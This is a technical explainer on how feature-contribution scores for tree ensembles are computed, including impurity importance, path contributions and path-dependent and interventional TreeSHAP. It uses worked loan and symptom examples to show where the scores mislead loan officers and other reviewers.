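# Feature-contribution scores for tree-based predictions: how they are computed, where they mislead, and whether they help human reviewers

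## What a contribution score says and who reads it

A contribution score measures how far one feature of a case, such as an applicant's debt, moved a model's prediction away from the model's average output. Many lenders, payment companies and hospitals use models to estimate risk from recorded facts about a person or transaction. The estimate alone gives the person who must act on it little to check, so developers often show a contribution score for each feature beside it. The reader can then see which facts raised the estimate and which lowered it.

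Reviewers usually see the scores as a bar chart. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI means explainable AI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe a screen they modelled on professional tools for fraud analysts. It shows the model's risk score, a bar for each feature's contribution, and short plain-language reasons that the software derives from those contributions. The analyst looks at these and the facts of the case, then marks the case as a risk or not.

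Loan staff work in a similar way. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025*, people still made lending decisions with the model's support, though banks sometimes automated small retail loans. In fraud detection, the models raised alerts and investigators followed them up. The banks did not agree on what it means to keep a human in the loop, and at some, a person's only role was to explain credit decisions to customers who asked. So the readers of these scores include loan officers and investigators who know their own field well but may know no machine learning and, less directly, customers who may not know either field.

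### Decision trees and a hundred loans

A feature is one recorded fact about a case, such as income, debt or the hour of a card payment. A decision tree repeatedly splits past cases into smaller groups, using one feature at each split. The final groups are called leaves. To predict the outcome of a new case, the tree finds the leaf the case falls into and returns the average outcome of the past cases there.

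Take 100 past loans, invented for illustration, with two features that each have two values.

| Debt | Income | Loans | Defaults | Tree A's default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| High | High | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Low | Low | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Low | High | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |

Tree A splits on debt first because debt separates the defaulters slightly better than income does. The default rate was 52% for high-debt borrowers and 10% for low-debt borrowers, compared with 50% for low-income borrowers and 12% for high-income borrowers. Tree A then splits the high-debt loans on income. It doesn't split the low-debt loans again because 10% of those borrowers defaulted at either income level, so a further split would gain nothing.

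Low income and high debt tend to occur together in these data. Correlation measures the linear relationship between two features on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is none. Of the 100 borrowers, 40 have both low income and high debt, 40 have neither, and 10 fall into each of the other two combinations, so the correlation between low income and high debt is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6. Only ten loans therefore provide evidence on people with high debt and high income, and two of those defaulted. A third default would have raised that leaf's value from 0.20 to 0.30.

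In practice, firms use tree ensembles, which are models that combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the past cases, with a random choice of features available for the splits, and averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting grows the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the outputs. Tree A fits in a table of four rows, but Ando Saabas points out in the blog post *Why model interpretation?* that a tree ten levels deep can already have thousands of nodes, and a forest has many such trees. People can't understand a model of that size by reading through its trees.

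### From the baseline to the prediction

Suppose a new applicant has high debt and low income. Tree A puts the risk at 0.60. The baseline, which is the model's average output over the 100 loans, is

(50 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.31.

The applicant's risk is therefore 0.29 above the baseline, and contribution scores divide this 0.29 between debt and income:

0.60 = 0.31 + score for debt + score for income.

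*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the same form for any number of features, with the prediction equal to a starting value plus one score for each feature. Lundberg and Lee call the starting value the base value, and Saabas calls it the bias. A positive score means that the feature raised this prediction, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Different sets of scores can give the same sum. A score of 0.29 for debt and 0 for income would satisfy the equation, and so would 0 for debt and 0.29 for income. Each method therefore needs a further rule for dividing the difference between the prediction and the base value among the features. When features are correlated, the choice of rule can change which one ranks highest.

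The scores are in the units of the model's output, which need not be a probability. The documentation of SHAP, a software package for computing such scores, warns that classifiers built with the boosting library XGBoost output log-odds by default, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. If Tree A did the same, the applicant's output would be 0.405 and the baseline −1.075, a gap of 1.48. Converted back to a probability, that baseline is about 0.25 rather than 0.31, because the average of the log-odds differs from the log-odds of the average probability. A loan officer could misread a bar of length 0.5 on a chart of these scores as fifty percentage points of risk, and the shape of the chart would not reveal the mistake.

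### One case and the whole model

Some scores describe a whole model, and others describe a single prediction. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. In *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee contrast the coefficient, which describes the whole model, with the product of the coefficient and one person's value for the feature, which describes only that person's prediction. They add that a single number for a feature across all cases may not make sense when a model has curved effects and interactions between features.

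Tree A has such an interaction. Moving from low to high income cuts the predicted risk by 0.40 for a borrower with high debt but doesn't change it for a borrower with low debt. A whole-model score for income combines both effects into one number. One common whole-model score is impurity importance, which measures how much a feature's splits reduce the mixing of labels (here, defaulters and non-defaulters), as a share of the reduction from all splits in the model. It can help a developer decide which features to keep, but it is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain a particular refusal.

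Both kinds of score are in wide use, often in the same firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports survey responses from 118 firms. Of those that used AI, 72% used feature importance, which ranks features for the model as a whole, and 64% used explanations based on Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing up a joint result. Bar charts of the two look much the same, so a reviewer needs to know which one is being shown.

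Scores for single cases are harder to interpret because a feature can have the same value in two cases and still receive different scores. A reader of Saabas's post compared two houses that differed only in living area and expected every other feature to score the same in both. Both houses had the same number of rooms, but that feature scored −96 for one and −44 for the other. Saabas replied that a change in one feature can send a case down a different branch, where the tree uses other features. For the same reason, a negative score for a feature in one case is not evidence that the feature lowers predictions in general.

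### Three questions a reader may bring

A loan officer who sees a long bar for debt may want to know what moved the model's output, what causes people to default, or what the applicant would have to change to get the loan. The wording of a chart rarely distinguishes these questions. Contribution scores explain only the model's output, by attributing the rise from 0.31 to 0.60 to the features that Tree A used. Chen and colleagues say they spell out what the scores mean because users have a long record of misreading model explanations. Most of the likely misreadings come from treating the scores as evidence about causes or remedies.

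The scores cannot show what caused the defaults, because the loan data cannot. Many of the 40 low-income, high-debt borrowers might have lost their jobs through illness, and the lost pay might have lowered their income, raised their debt and led them to default. Or the debt itself might have caused the defaults. The table of 100 loans would be the same in either case, so Tree A and every score computed from it would be the same too. Only evidence from outside the table could distinguish the two explanations.

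The scores do not show what causes an outcome, though the temptation to read them that way is strongest in medicine. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) remark that in medical applications the patterns a model uncovers often matter more than its accuracy, and they present their tools as a way to identify risk factors for death in the general population. A risk factor in this sense is a feature associated with higher predicted mortality, which does not establish that treating it would save lives.

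A refused applicant will mostly want to know what to change, and contribution scores can't settle that because they are computed without the lender's cut-off. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.25, the applicant at 0.60 could qualify by reducing debt, which lowers the prediction to 0.10, or by earning more, which lowers it to 0.20. If the cut-off is 0.15, only reducing debt would be enough, yet the contribution scores are the same. To answer the applicant, someone has to rerun the model with the changed facts and compare the result with the cut-off. That shows what the lender would decide. Whether paying off the debt would actually make the applicant less likely to default is again a question about causes.

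### How widely tree ensembles are still used

Much of the work on contribution scores concerns tree ensembles, which banks still rely on for tabular data (rows and columns, like the loan table). Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. They caution against generalising from so few banks. In the British survey of 2024, which is broader but now two years old, gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI uses firms reported, followed by transformers, the models behind today's chatbots, at 10%.

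Accuracy is a weaker reason to choose tree-based models than it was in 2019, when Lundberg and colleagues wrote that they consistently outperformed standard neural networks on tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, on 1,815 datasets, using default settings and taking the best result from each family. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that boosted trees were still strong, but that neural networks matched them when given more computing time and pretrained models did better on small datasets.

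Jiang and colleagues found that trees were much faster than neural networks and outperformed them more often when features had lopsided distributions, as incomes and debts commonly do. Trees will probably stay in use for credit and fraud work for some time, although these benchmarks only measure performance and don't show what firms will choose.

### A short history

Researchers displayed contributions beside predictions before software made the practice common. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) opened *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with a Titanic passenger whose chance of survival a simple model put at 67%, against 32% for passengers overall. Being female raised the figure, while travelling third class and being an adult lowered it. They hoped such a display would make predictions easier to understand and trust, especially for doctors, who were reluctant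 to use machine learning. Earlier general methods had hidden one feature at a time and watched the output. This fails when either of two features would be enough by itself, because hiding one changes nothing and both score zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every combination of known and hidden features, and proved that their scores were Shapley values. For forests, *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) proposed scores for single predictions. Saabas, working independently, devised a method that follows a case down each tree and credits the features along the way, which was available by August 2015 in the software package TreeInterpreter. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods shared one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values met three conditions they considered desirable. They named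 their approach SHAP. In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues published a fast, exact algorithm for tree ensembles, and observed that Saabas's method does the same calculation for only one of the many possible orders of the features.

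## Computing scores from a tree's splits

At every split, a trained tree stores how many past cases went each way and the average outcome of each group. Software can turn these figures into two kinds of scores with almost no extra computation. Impurity importance scores features for the whole model, while path contributions, the scores from Saabas's method, do so for a single case.

### Impurity importance

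Gini impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. If a share p of a group defaulted, its impurity is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random draws from the group give different outcomes. Impurity is 0 when all or none of the group defaulted and peaks at 0.5 when half did. Of the 100 loans used to build Tree A, 31 ended in default, so the impurity at the root (the top of the tree) is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.4278.

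The debt split produces a high-debt group, where 52% defaulted and the impurity is 0.4992, and a low-debt group, where 10% defaulted and the impurity is 0.18. Each group holds half the loans, so the average impurity is 0.3396, a drop of 0.0882. A first split on income would have lowered it by only 0.0722. The income split then divides the 50 high-debt loans into 40 with an impurity of 0.48 and 10 with an impurity of 0.32. Half of all loans reach this split, so its drop is multiplied by one half.

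| Split | Impurity before | Average impurity after | Drop | Share of loans reaching the split | Weighted drop | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.4278 | 0.3396 | 0.0882 | 1.0 | 0.0882 | 77.5% |
| Income | 0.4992 | 0.4480 | 0.0512 | 0.5 | 0.0256 | 22.5% |

A deeper tree may split on the same feature many times, and the feature's score is then the sum of the drops from all those splits. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition for a forest, which is the average of these sums over all the trees. The Python library scikit-learn also rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, according to the online guide *Feature Importance*.

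Boosting libraries report a related quantity called gain, the reduction in the model's training error from a split. In XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, "gain" is a feature's average per split and "total_gain" is the sum, whereas LightGBM uses "gain" for the sum. Suppose debt appears in 20 splits that each reduce the error by 2, and postcode appears in one split that reduces it by 10. Postcode ranks first by average gain (10 to 2), but debt ranks first by total gain (40 to 10). Both libraries can also count the splits that use each feature, and XGBoost's scoring function returns this count by default. A chart headed "feature importance" could show average gain, total gain or the number of splits.

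### Credit for noise

Impurity importance uses the training data, so a split that fits only noise in that data still adds to its feature's score. A scikit-learn documentation example, *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, demonstrates this with a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The developers added two columns of random numbers to the passenger data, one with a different value for every passenger and one with only three possible values. The forest classified every training passenger correctly but only 81.4% of the test passengers. Impurity importance ranked the first random column among the top features. The second scored far lower, though still above zero.

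The two random columns were equally useless, so the difference between them must come from the number of values they can take. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, isolated this effect by simulation. They generated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and drew the outcomes independently of all five. Over 1,000 repetitions, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. In a second simulation, the two-category feature did predict the outcome, with a 30% chance of a positive result in one category and 70% in the other. Its average importance barely rose, and the uninformative features still outranked it.

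The training procedure keeps the best split it finds, so a feature that allows more splits is more likely to produce a good one by luck. A feature with two categories allows one split, one with four unordered categories allows seven, and one with twenty allows more than half a million. In a credit model, this would favour an occupation code or an exact income over a yes-or-no record of past default.

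To correct the problem, Strobl and colleagues recommended forests that choose features by a significance test and grow each tree on a subsample drawn without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, instead corrected the importance measure itself, and their version is almost as fast to compute as the original. The developer has to know about the problem and choose one of these methods, because the ordinary calculation does not reveal it.

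### Permutation importance

Another whole-model score comes from shuffling one feature's values among the cases and recording how much the model's accuracy falls. Developers can use cases held back from training, and in scikit-learn's example both random columns then scored close to zero. The scores can mislead when features are correlated. Shuffling income across the 100 loans would put about 25 borrowers in the high-debt, high-income group instead of 10, and that group's predicted risk is based on the least evidence. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, generated 2,000 cases from a known formula with ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9. The scores for random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others with exactly the same effect, while the scores for a linear model ranked all five equally. The forests and networks had to extrapolate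 to combinations of values that were rare in their training data.

The remedies that Hooker and Mentch tested require either retraining the model or modelling how each feature depends on the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, make the same diagnosis and propose restricted versions that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. Extra credit for correlated features may help geneticists locate the region of a relevant variant, as *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* points out. But this extra credit also makes the ranking a doubtful standard for judging other scores. Wang, Mao and colleagues use the ranking this way in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*.

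### A whole-model chart beside one person's prediction

Suppose a lender displays a chart of Tree A's impurity importance, 77.5% for debt and 22.5% for income, beside the prediction for someone with high debt and high income. The predicted risk is 0.20, below the average of 0.31. The high debt pushed the estimate up, and only the high income brought it below average, but a loan officer looking at the chart would naturally conclude that debt was the main reason for the result. For an applicant with low debt, Tree A doesn't use income, yet the chart still gives income 22.5%. The chart describes the model correctly, so checking its numbers would not expose the officer's mistake.

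Sutera and colleagues propose a version of impurity importance for single cases. It follows the case down the tree and credits each feature with the impurity before its split minus the impurity of the group the case enters. A forest averages these differences over its trees. For the applicant with high debt and low income, the scores are

debt: 0.4278 − 0.4992 = −0.0714

income: 0.4992 − 0.4800 = +0.0192.

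A feature's scores, averaged over the training cases, equal its whole-model importance. In Tree A, debt scores −0.0714 for each of the 50 high-debt borrowers and +0.2478 for each of the 50 low-debt borrowers. The average is 0.0882, which matches debt's importance in the table above.

The negative score for debt means that the outcome became harder to predict, not that debt lowered the predicted risk. High-debt borrowers split almost evenly between default and repayment, while most borrowers overall repaid. Impurity is the same for a group with 10% defaults as for one with 90%, so these scores can't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. Sutera and colleagues see an advantage in scores that don't depend on how the model scales its output, and they may be right when the goal is to study which features carry information. A loan officer judging a risk of 0.60 would probably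 find the scores confusing.

### Path contributions

Path contributions use the same walk down the tree but record the average outcome instead of the impurity. The applicant starts at the baseline of 0.31. Among borrowers with high debt the average is 0.52, so debt gets +0.21. Among those who also have low income it is 0.60, so income gets +0.08:

0.60 = 0.31 + 0.21 + 0.08.

If a path splits on the same feature more than once, the feature's score is the sum of the changes. The intermediate averages cancel out, so the baseline and the scores always add up to the prediction. The three kinds of score give very different pictures of the same borrowers, with debt first and income second in each cell:

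| Borrower | Predicted risk | Impurity importance | Per-case impurity score | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, low income | 0.60 | 77.5%, 22.5% | −0.071, +0.019 | +0.21, +0.08 |
| High debt, high income | 0.20 | 77.5%, 22.5% | −0.071, +0.179 | +0.21, −0.32 |
| Low debt, either income | 0.10 | 77.5%, 22.5% | +0.248, 0 | −0.21, 0 |

A forest averages its trees' path contributions, just as it averages their predictions. Suppose a second tree, trained on the same loans, splits only on income. It moves the applicant's prediction from 0.31 to 0.50, so income scores +0.19. Averaging the two trees gives a prediction of 0.55, with scores of +0.105 for debt and +0.135 for income. Income now ranks first, although debt scored well above income in Tree A.

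In a boosted model, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in the individual trees. Libraries such as XGBoost shrink leaf values towards zero to limit overfitting, so the average of the leaves below a node can differ from the value the node would have returned if the tree had stopped there. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) gives an example with two equally predictive features, where the random seed decides which one the tree splits on first. The tree's starting value is −1/18 or 1/18, depending on the seed, when calculated from leaf averages, but always 0 when the nodes' own values are used.

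A feature scores zero in a tree if the case's path never splits on it, as with income for low-debt borrowers. In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations of single predictions should follow this rule, and show that TreeSHAP, the fast Shapley-value algorithm for trees, can give such features nonzero scores.

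Noise in the training data can affect path contributions. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports that they gave troubling results in a Titanic model that included an ID column, even after the IDs were shuffled at random. Such a score is accurate in one sense, because the model did use the ID. A reviewer who recognises that the ID is meaningless has found a fault in the model, but may miss the same fault when the feature is an obscure product code.

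### Credit depends on the order of the splits

Debt's score in Tree A is the change in the average when only debt is known. Income's score is the further change among people with high debt. Low income alone would have moved the average by 0.19, so income's score of 0.08 reflects its place in the tree as well as its effect. A tree that split on income first could return the same four risks but give income a higher score than debt.

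The dependence on order can produce plainly wrong comparisons. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, constructed two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough, with equal numbers of past cases in the four leaves. In Model A the risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. Cough is then the more informative symptom, so Model B splits on it first. For a patient with both symptoms, the averages along the path and the resulting scores are:

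| Model | Baseline | After first split | Prediction | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fever first | 20 | 40 | 80 | +20 | +40 |
| B, cough first | 25 | 50 | 90 | +40 | +25 |

The two symptoms play identical roles in Model A, yet cough's score is twice fever's because the tree splits on cough second. In Model B, cough has a larger effect than it did in Model A, and larger than fever's, but its score drops from 40 to 25 and is now lower than fever's. Lundberg, Erion and Lee call a method inconsistent if a feature's score can fall when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. Gain is also inconsistent, because cough's share of the reduction in mean squared error falls from 800 out of 1,200 in Model A to 625 out of 1,425 in Model B.

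Longer chains of conditions make the imbalance worse, as Lundberg and colleagues observed in 2019. Suppose the risk is 80 if a patient has all three symptoms and 0 otherwise, and the eight combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with all three, the average risk rises from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 as the tree splits on each symptom. The symptoms would score 10, 20 and 40, even though they matter equally.

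In a small test of intuition in the 2018 paper, the researchers showed Model A's tree to 34 people recruited online, who were not selected for knowledge of machine learning, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the symptoms. Most often, people divided it equally. Fewer gave fever the larger share, and fewer still gave it to cough, as the path method does. This is some evidence that readers would not expect the path method's result, but an equal split is also the easiest answer to give in such a symmetrical example.

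As a remedy, Lundberg, Erion and Lee propose Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all possible orders. Software has largely adopted them. XGBoost computed path contributions when Lundberg and Lee (2017) criticised the method in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*. It now returns Shapley values by default, and its documentation advises against the approximate alternative. The SHAP package keeps the path method as a fast option, with a warning that it gives too much weight to lower splits. The documentation for ELI5, a library for inspecting models, still describes the path method as the library's way of explaining XGBoost predictions.

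For random forests, the choice may matter less than the fever example suggests. Loecher (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared the two methods on 164 classification problems and found extremely similar scores and rankings. Sutera and colleagues found an average correlation close to 1 between the sizes of the two sets of scores in forests of 1,000 trees that recognised handwritten digits. This is probably because a forest's random choice of features varies the order of the splits, so averaging over trees also partly averages over orders. If every split used a feature picked entirely at random, then with unlimited data and trees the path contributions would become Shapley values. But ordinary forests pick the best of several candidates at each split, so strong features tend to stay near the top. The scores are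 also meant to describe individual applicants, and even with a high average correlation, the two methods can rank features differently for some of them.

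## Computing Shapley values for tree ensembles

Path contributions follow the single order in which the tree splits on its features, whereas Shapley values average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. Tree A has two features, so there are only two orders and the calculation is short.

The calculation starts from a value function, v(S), which is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. For the applicant with high debt and low income, Tree A gives

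v(nothing) = 0.31

v(debt) = 0.52

v(income) = 0.35

v(debt and income) = 0.60.

Only v(income) is new. Because debt is unknown, the calculation follows both branches of the debt split and weights them by the number of training loans that went down each (50 and 50). With low income, the high-debt branch gives 0.60 and the low-debt branch gives 0.10, so v(income) is their average, 0.35.

| Order | Debt | Income |
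|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.52 − 0.31 = +0.21 | 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08 |
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.35 = +0.25 | 0.35 − 0.31 = +0.04 |
| Average | +0.23 | +0.06 |

The top row repeats the path contributions, and the bottom row holds the Shapley values. They add up as before: 0.31 + 0.23 + 0.06 = 0.60.

For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

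where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in expected output when i becomes known after the features in S. The fraction in front is a weight. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, describe it as the share of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come first and i comes next. With three features there are six orders. A given feature comes first in two of them, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3. Each of the other two features comes before it alone in one order, for a weight of 1/6 each, and both come before it in two orders, for a weight of 1/3.

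### What the formula guarantees

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only formula with four properties:

- The scores add up to the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known. For a prediction, that is the output minus the baseline.
- Two features get equal scores if adding either one to any set of the other features changes v by the same amount.
- A feature that never changes v scores zero.
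- If two models are added together, each feature's scores add up too.

Lundberg and colleagues derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, including consistency, which path contributions lack. In the fever and cough example, Shapley values give each symptom 30 of the 60 points in Model A. In Model B, cough rises to 35 and fever stays at 30.

All of these guarantees concern v, and they are weaker than they may sound. For a borrower with low debt and high income, Tree A predicts a risk of 0.10 and doesn't use income to reach it, yet income scores −0.08 and debt −0.13. Knowing income alone lowers the expected output from 0.31 to 0.15, and the average over orders includes that step. Because income changes v, the zero-score property doesn't apply. Campbell and colleagues object to this kind of score.

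Nor do the properties settle what v should be. There is one set of Shapley values for each value function, and v as calculated above depends on how the tree happens to be arranged. Suppose Tree B splits on income first and then splits both groups on debt, so that it returns the same four risks as Tree A. For our applicant, v(income) is now 0.50 and v(debt) is 0.40. The scores become

debt: half of (0.40 − 0.31) + (0.60 − 0.50) = +0.095

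income: half of (0.50 − 0.31) + (0.60 − 0.40) = +0.195.

The two trees make identical predictions for every borrower, but debt ranks first in Tree A and income ranks first in Tree B. Averaging over orders removes the influence of split order from the formula, but some of it returns through the value function, v. Shapley values are called path-dependent when v comes from the tree's own case counts. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge this weakness of the path-dependent version and describe it as the most widely used in practice because it takes little computation.

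In both trees, lowering debt would cut the prediction by 0.50 and raising income would cut it by 0.40, but neither pair of scores is in that proportion.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every set

For a larger tree, the obvious approach is to compute v for every possible set of known features. Each of M features can be known or unknown, so there are 2^M sets, or just over a million for 20 features. For T trees with up to L leaves each, Lundberg and colleagues give a running time on the order of T × L × M × 2^M, so this approach would be impractical for a model with a hundred features.

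TreeSHAP gets the same scores from one walk through each tree. It relies on v being a sum over the leaves, where each leaf's term is its value multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to the leaf. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of training cases that took the branch towards the leaf. If it is known, the factor is 1 when the applicant takes that branch and 0 otherwise.

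| Leaf of Tree A | v(nothing) | v(debt) | v(income) | v(both) | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, low income (0.60) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.27 | +0.09 |
| High debt, high income (0.20) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Low debt (0.10) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.23 | +0.06 |

The top-left figure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.24, because half of all borrowers had high debt and 80% of those had low income. Once debt is known, the factor of 0.5 becomes 1 and the figure doubles to 0.48. The last two columns show the results of applying the Shapley formula to each leaf separately, and their totals match the scores found earlier.

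A feature that doesn't appear on the path to a leaf can't change that leaf's part of v. Laberge and Pequignot prove that software can drop such features from the formula without changing the other features' scores. The calculation for a leaf ten splits down therefore involves at most ten features, even if the model has hundreds.

Ten features still make 1,024 sets, and TreeSHAP doesn't list those either. As it descends the tree, it records what share of all sets would reach the current node, and it updates the record at each split. The record has a separate entry for each set size, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on how many features are known.

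At a leaf, the algorithm removes one feature at a time from the record, which leaves the combined weight of all the sets without that feature. When it removes debt at the top leaf in the table, only income remains. Income's factor is 0.8 when income is unknown and 1 when it is known, so the average is 0.9. Debt's factor rises from 0.5 to 1 when debt becomes known, so the leaf contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.60 = 0.27 to debt's score, as in the table.

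Trees often split on the same feature more than once. Suppose a path checks whether income is below 40,000 and later whether it is below 25,000. Income is either known at both splits or unknown at both, so it must count as one feature. When the algorithm reaches the lower split, it undoes the earlier entry for income, combines the two splits and enters the result. If half the cases passed the upper split and 40% of those passed the lower one, the combined factor for unknown income is 0.2. Lundberg and colleagues call entering a split EXTEND and undoing an entry UNWIND.

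Removing one feature from the record takes up to D steps in a tree of depth D, and a leaf has up to D features to remove. For T trees with up to L leaves each, the total number of operations is therefore on the order of T × L × D². With 100 features and trees of depth 10, the fast algorithm needs about 100 operations per leaf instead of about 10³². In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues reported that they could explain a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. They later checked the fast algorithm against the slow one on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

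Methods that work for any model have to sample the sets of features instead, which adds noise to the scores. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that reaching a low level of noise on their kidney-disease data, with 333 features, would have taken almost two days of processor time. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, but its scores are exact only for the chosen value function. The path-dependent scores for Tree A and Tree B are both exact in this sense.

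### Comparing the case with background data

To compute v, the interventional version instead keeps the applicant's values for the known features, copies the unknown ones from a case in the background data, and runs the model on the resulting hybrid. It then averages the outputs over all the background cases. Chen and colleagues show that the applicant's score is the average of the scores obtained by comparing the applicant with each background case separately.

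With the 100 loans as background data, Tree A needs only four different comparisons:

| Background borrower | Loans | Predicted risk | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, low income | 40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt, high income | 10 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Low debt, low income | 10 | 0.10 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Low debt, high income | 40 | 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Average | | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.12 |

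When the applicant and the background borrower differ in only one feature, that feature accounts for the whole difference in predicted risk. In the fourth comparison, they differ in both features. Raising debt alone increases the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, while lowering income alone leaves it at 0.10. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders of change gives 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for income.

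The interventional scores differ from the path-dependent scores of 0.23 and 0.06 because v(debt) is 0.40 instead of 0.52. The interventional version fills in incomes from all 100 borrowers, half of whom had low incomes. At Tree A's income split, the path-dependent version uses only the 50 high-debt borrowers, 80% of whom had low incomes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, also notes that the two versions give different scores when features are correlated. Tree B would give the same interventional scores as Tree A because both trees make the same predictions for the hybrids.

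The algorithm walks down the tree with the applicant and one background case together. If a split sends both the same way, it follows them and records nothing. If they part, it explores both branches and notes whether the feature's value came from the applicant or from the background case. Suppose that, on the way to a leaf with value u, the two parted on n features, and k of those values came from the applicant. Then each of the k features receives

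+u × (k − 1)! (n − k)! / n!

and each of the others receives

−u × k! (n − k − 1)! / n!.

In the fourth comparison, the applicant's debt and income together lead to the leaf at 0.60, which gives each feature +0.30. The applicant's debt with the background borrower's income leads to the leaf at 0.20, which gives debt +0.10 and income −0.10. The background borrower's debt leads to the leaf at 0.10. Only debt separates the two borrowers on that path, so debt receives −0.10 and income receives nothing. The sums are 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for income, as in the table.

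The algorithm doesn't need to list every set of features because, among the features that separate the two cases on the path to a leaf, only one combination of known features reaches that leaf. Laberge and Pequignot gave a detailed proof in 2022, noting that the original paper had presented the algorithm without one. They also extended it to categorical features, such as occupation, that developers store as several yes-or-no columns. The SHAP package did not support this at the time and would have given each column its own score.

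The algorithm also saves time by passing the positive and negative amounts back up the tree, which lets it score all features in a single walk. Each comparison then takes about as long as visiting every node once, so the total time for R background cases is of the order of T × R × L. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases in their experiments, and Chen and colleagues say that 100 to 1,000 work well. At depth 10, the path-dependent algorithm's factor of D² is 100, so the two algorithms take a similar amount of time.

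The choice of background data also changes the baseline. If the lender compared the applicant only with the ten borrowers who had high debt and high income, the baseline would be 0.20, income would score +0.40 and debt would score zero. Those scores would correctly explain why this applicant looks riskier than those ten borrowers, but a reviewer who mistook the baseline for the average of all borrowers would misread them.

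### From one tree to an ensemble

When models are added together, their scores add too, so software can explain each tree separately and combine the results, as it does with path contributions. For the earlier two-tree forest, the path-dependent scores are +0.115 for debt and +0.125 for income. The path contributions were +0.105 for debt and +0.135 for income, so the two methods already nearly agree.

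Boosted classifiers add their trees' outputs in log-odds because the sum could exceed 1 or fall below 0, which a probability can't. The software converts the total to a probability only at the end, so the feature-contribution scores add up on the log-odds scale.

If Tree A's leaves stored log-odds, the applicant's path-dependent scores would be

0.405 = −1.075 + 1.212 (debt) + 0.269 (income), with a rounding difference in the last digit.

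The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds x back into a probability, which here rises from 25.4% to 60%. The separate scores have no fixed equivalent in percentage points:

| Order of adding the scores | After the first score | Debt adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 53.4% | 28.0 points | 6.6 points |
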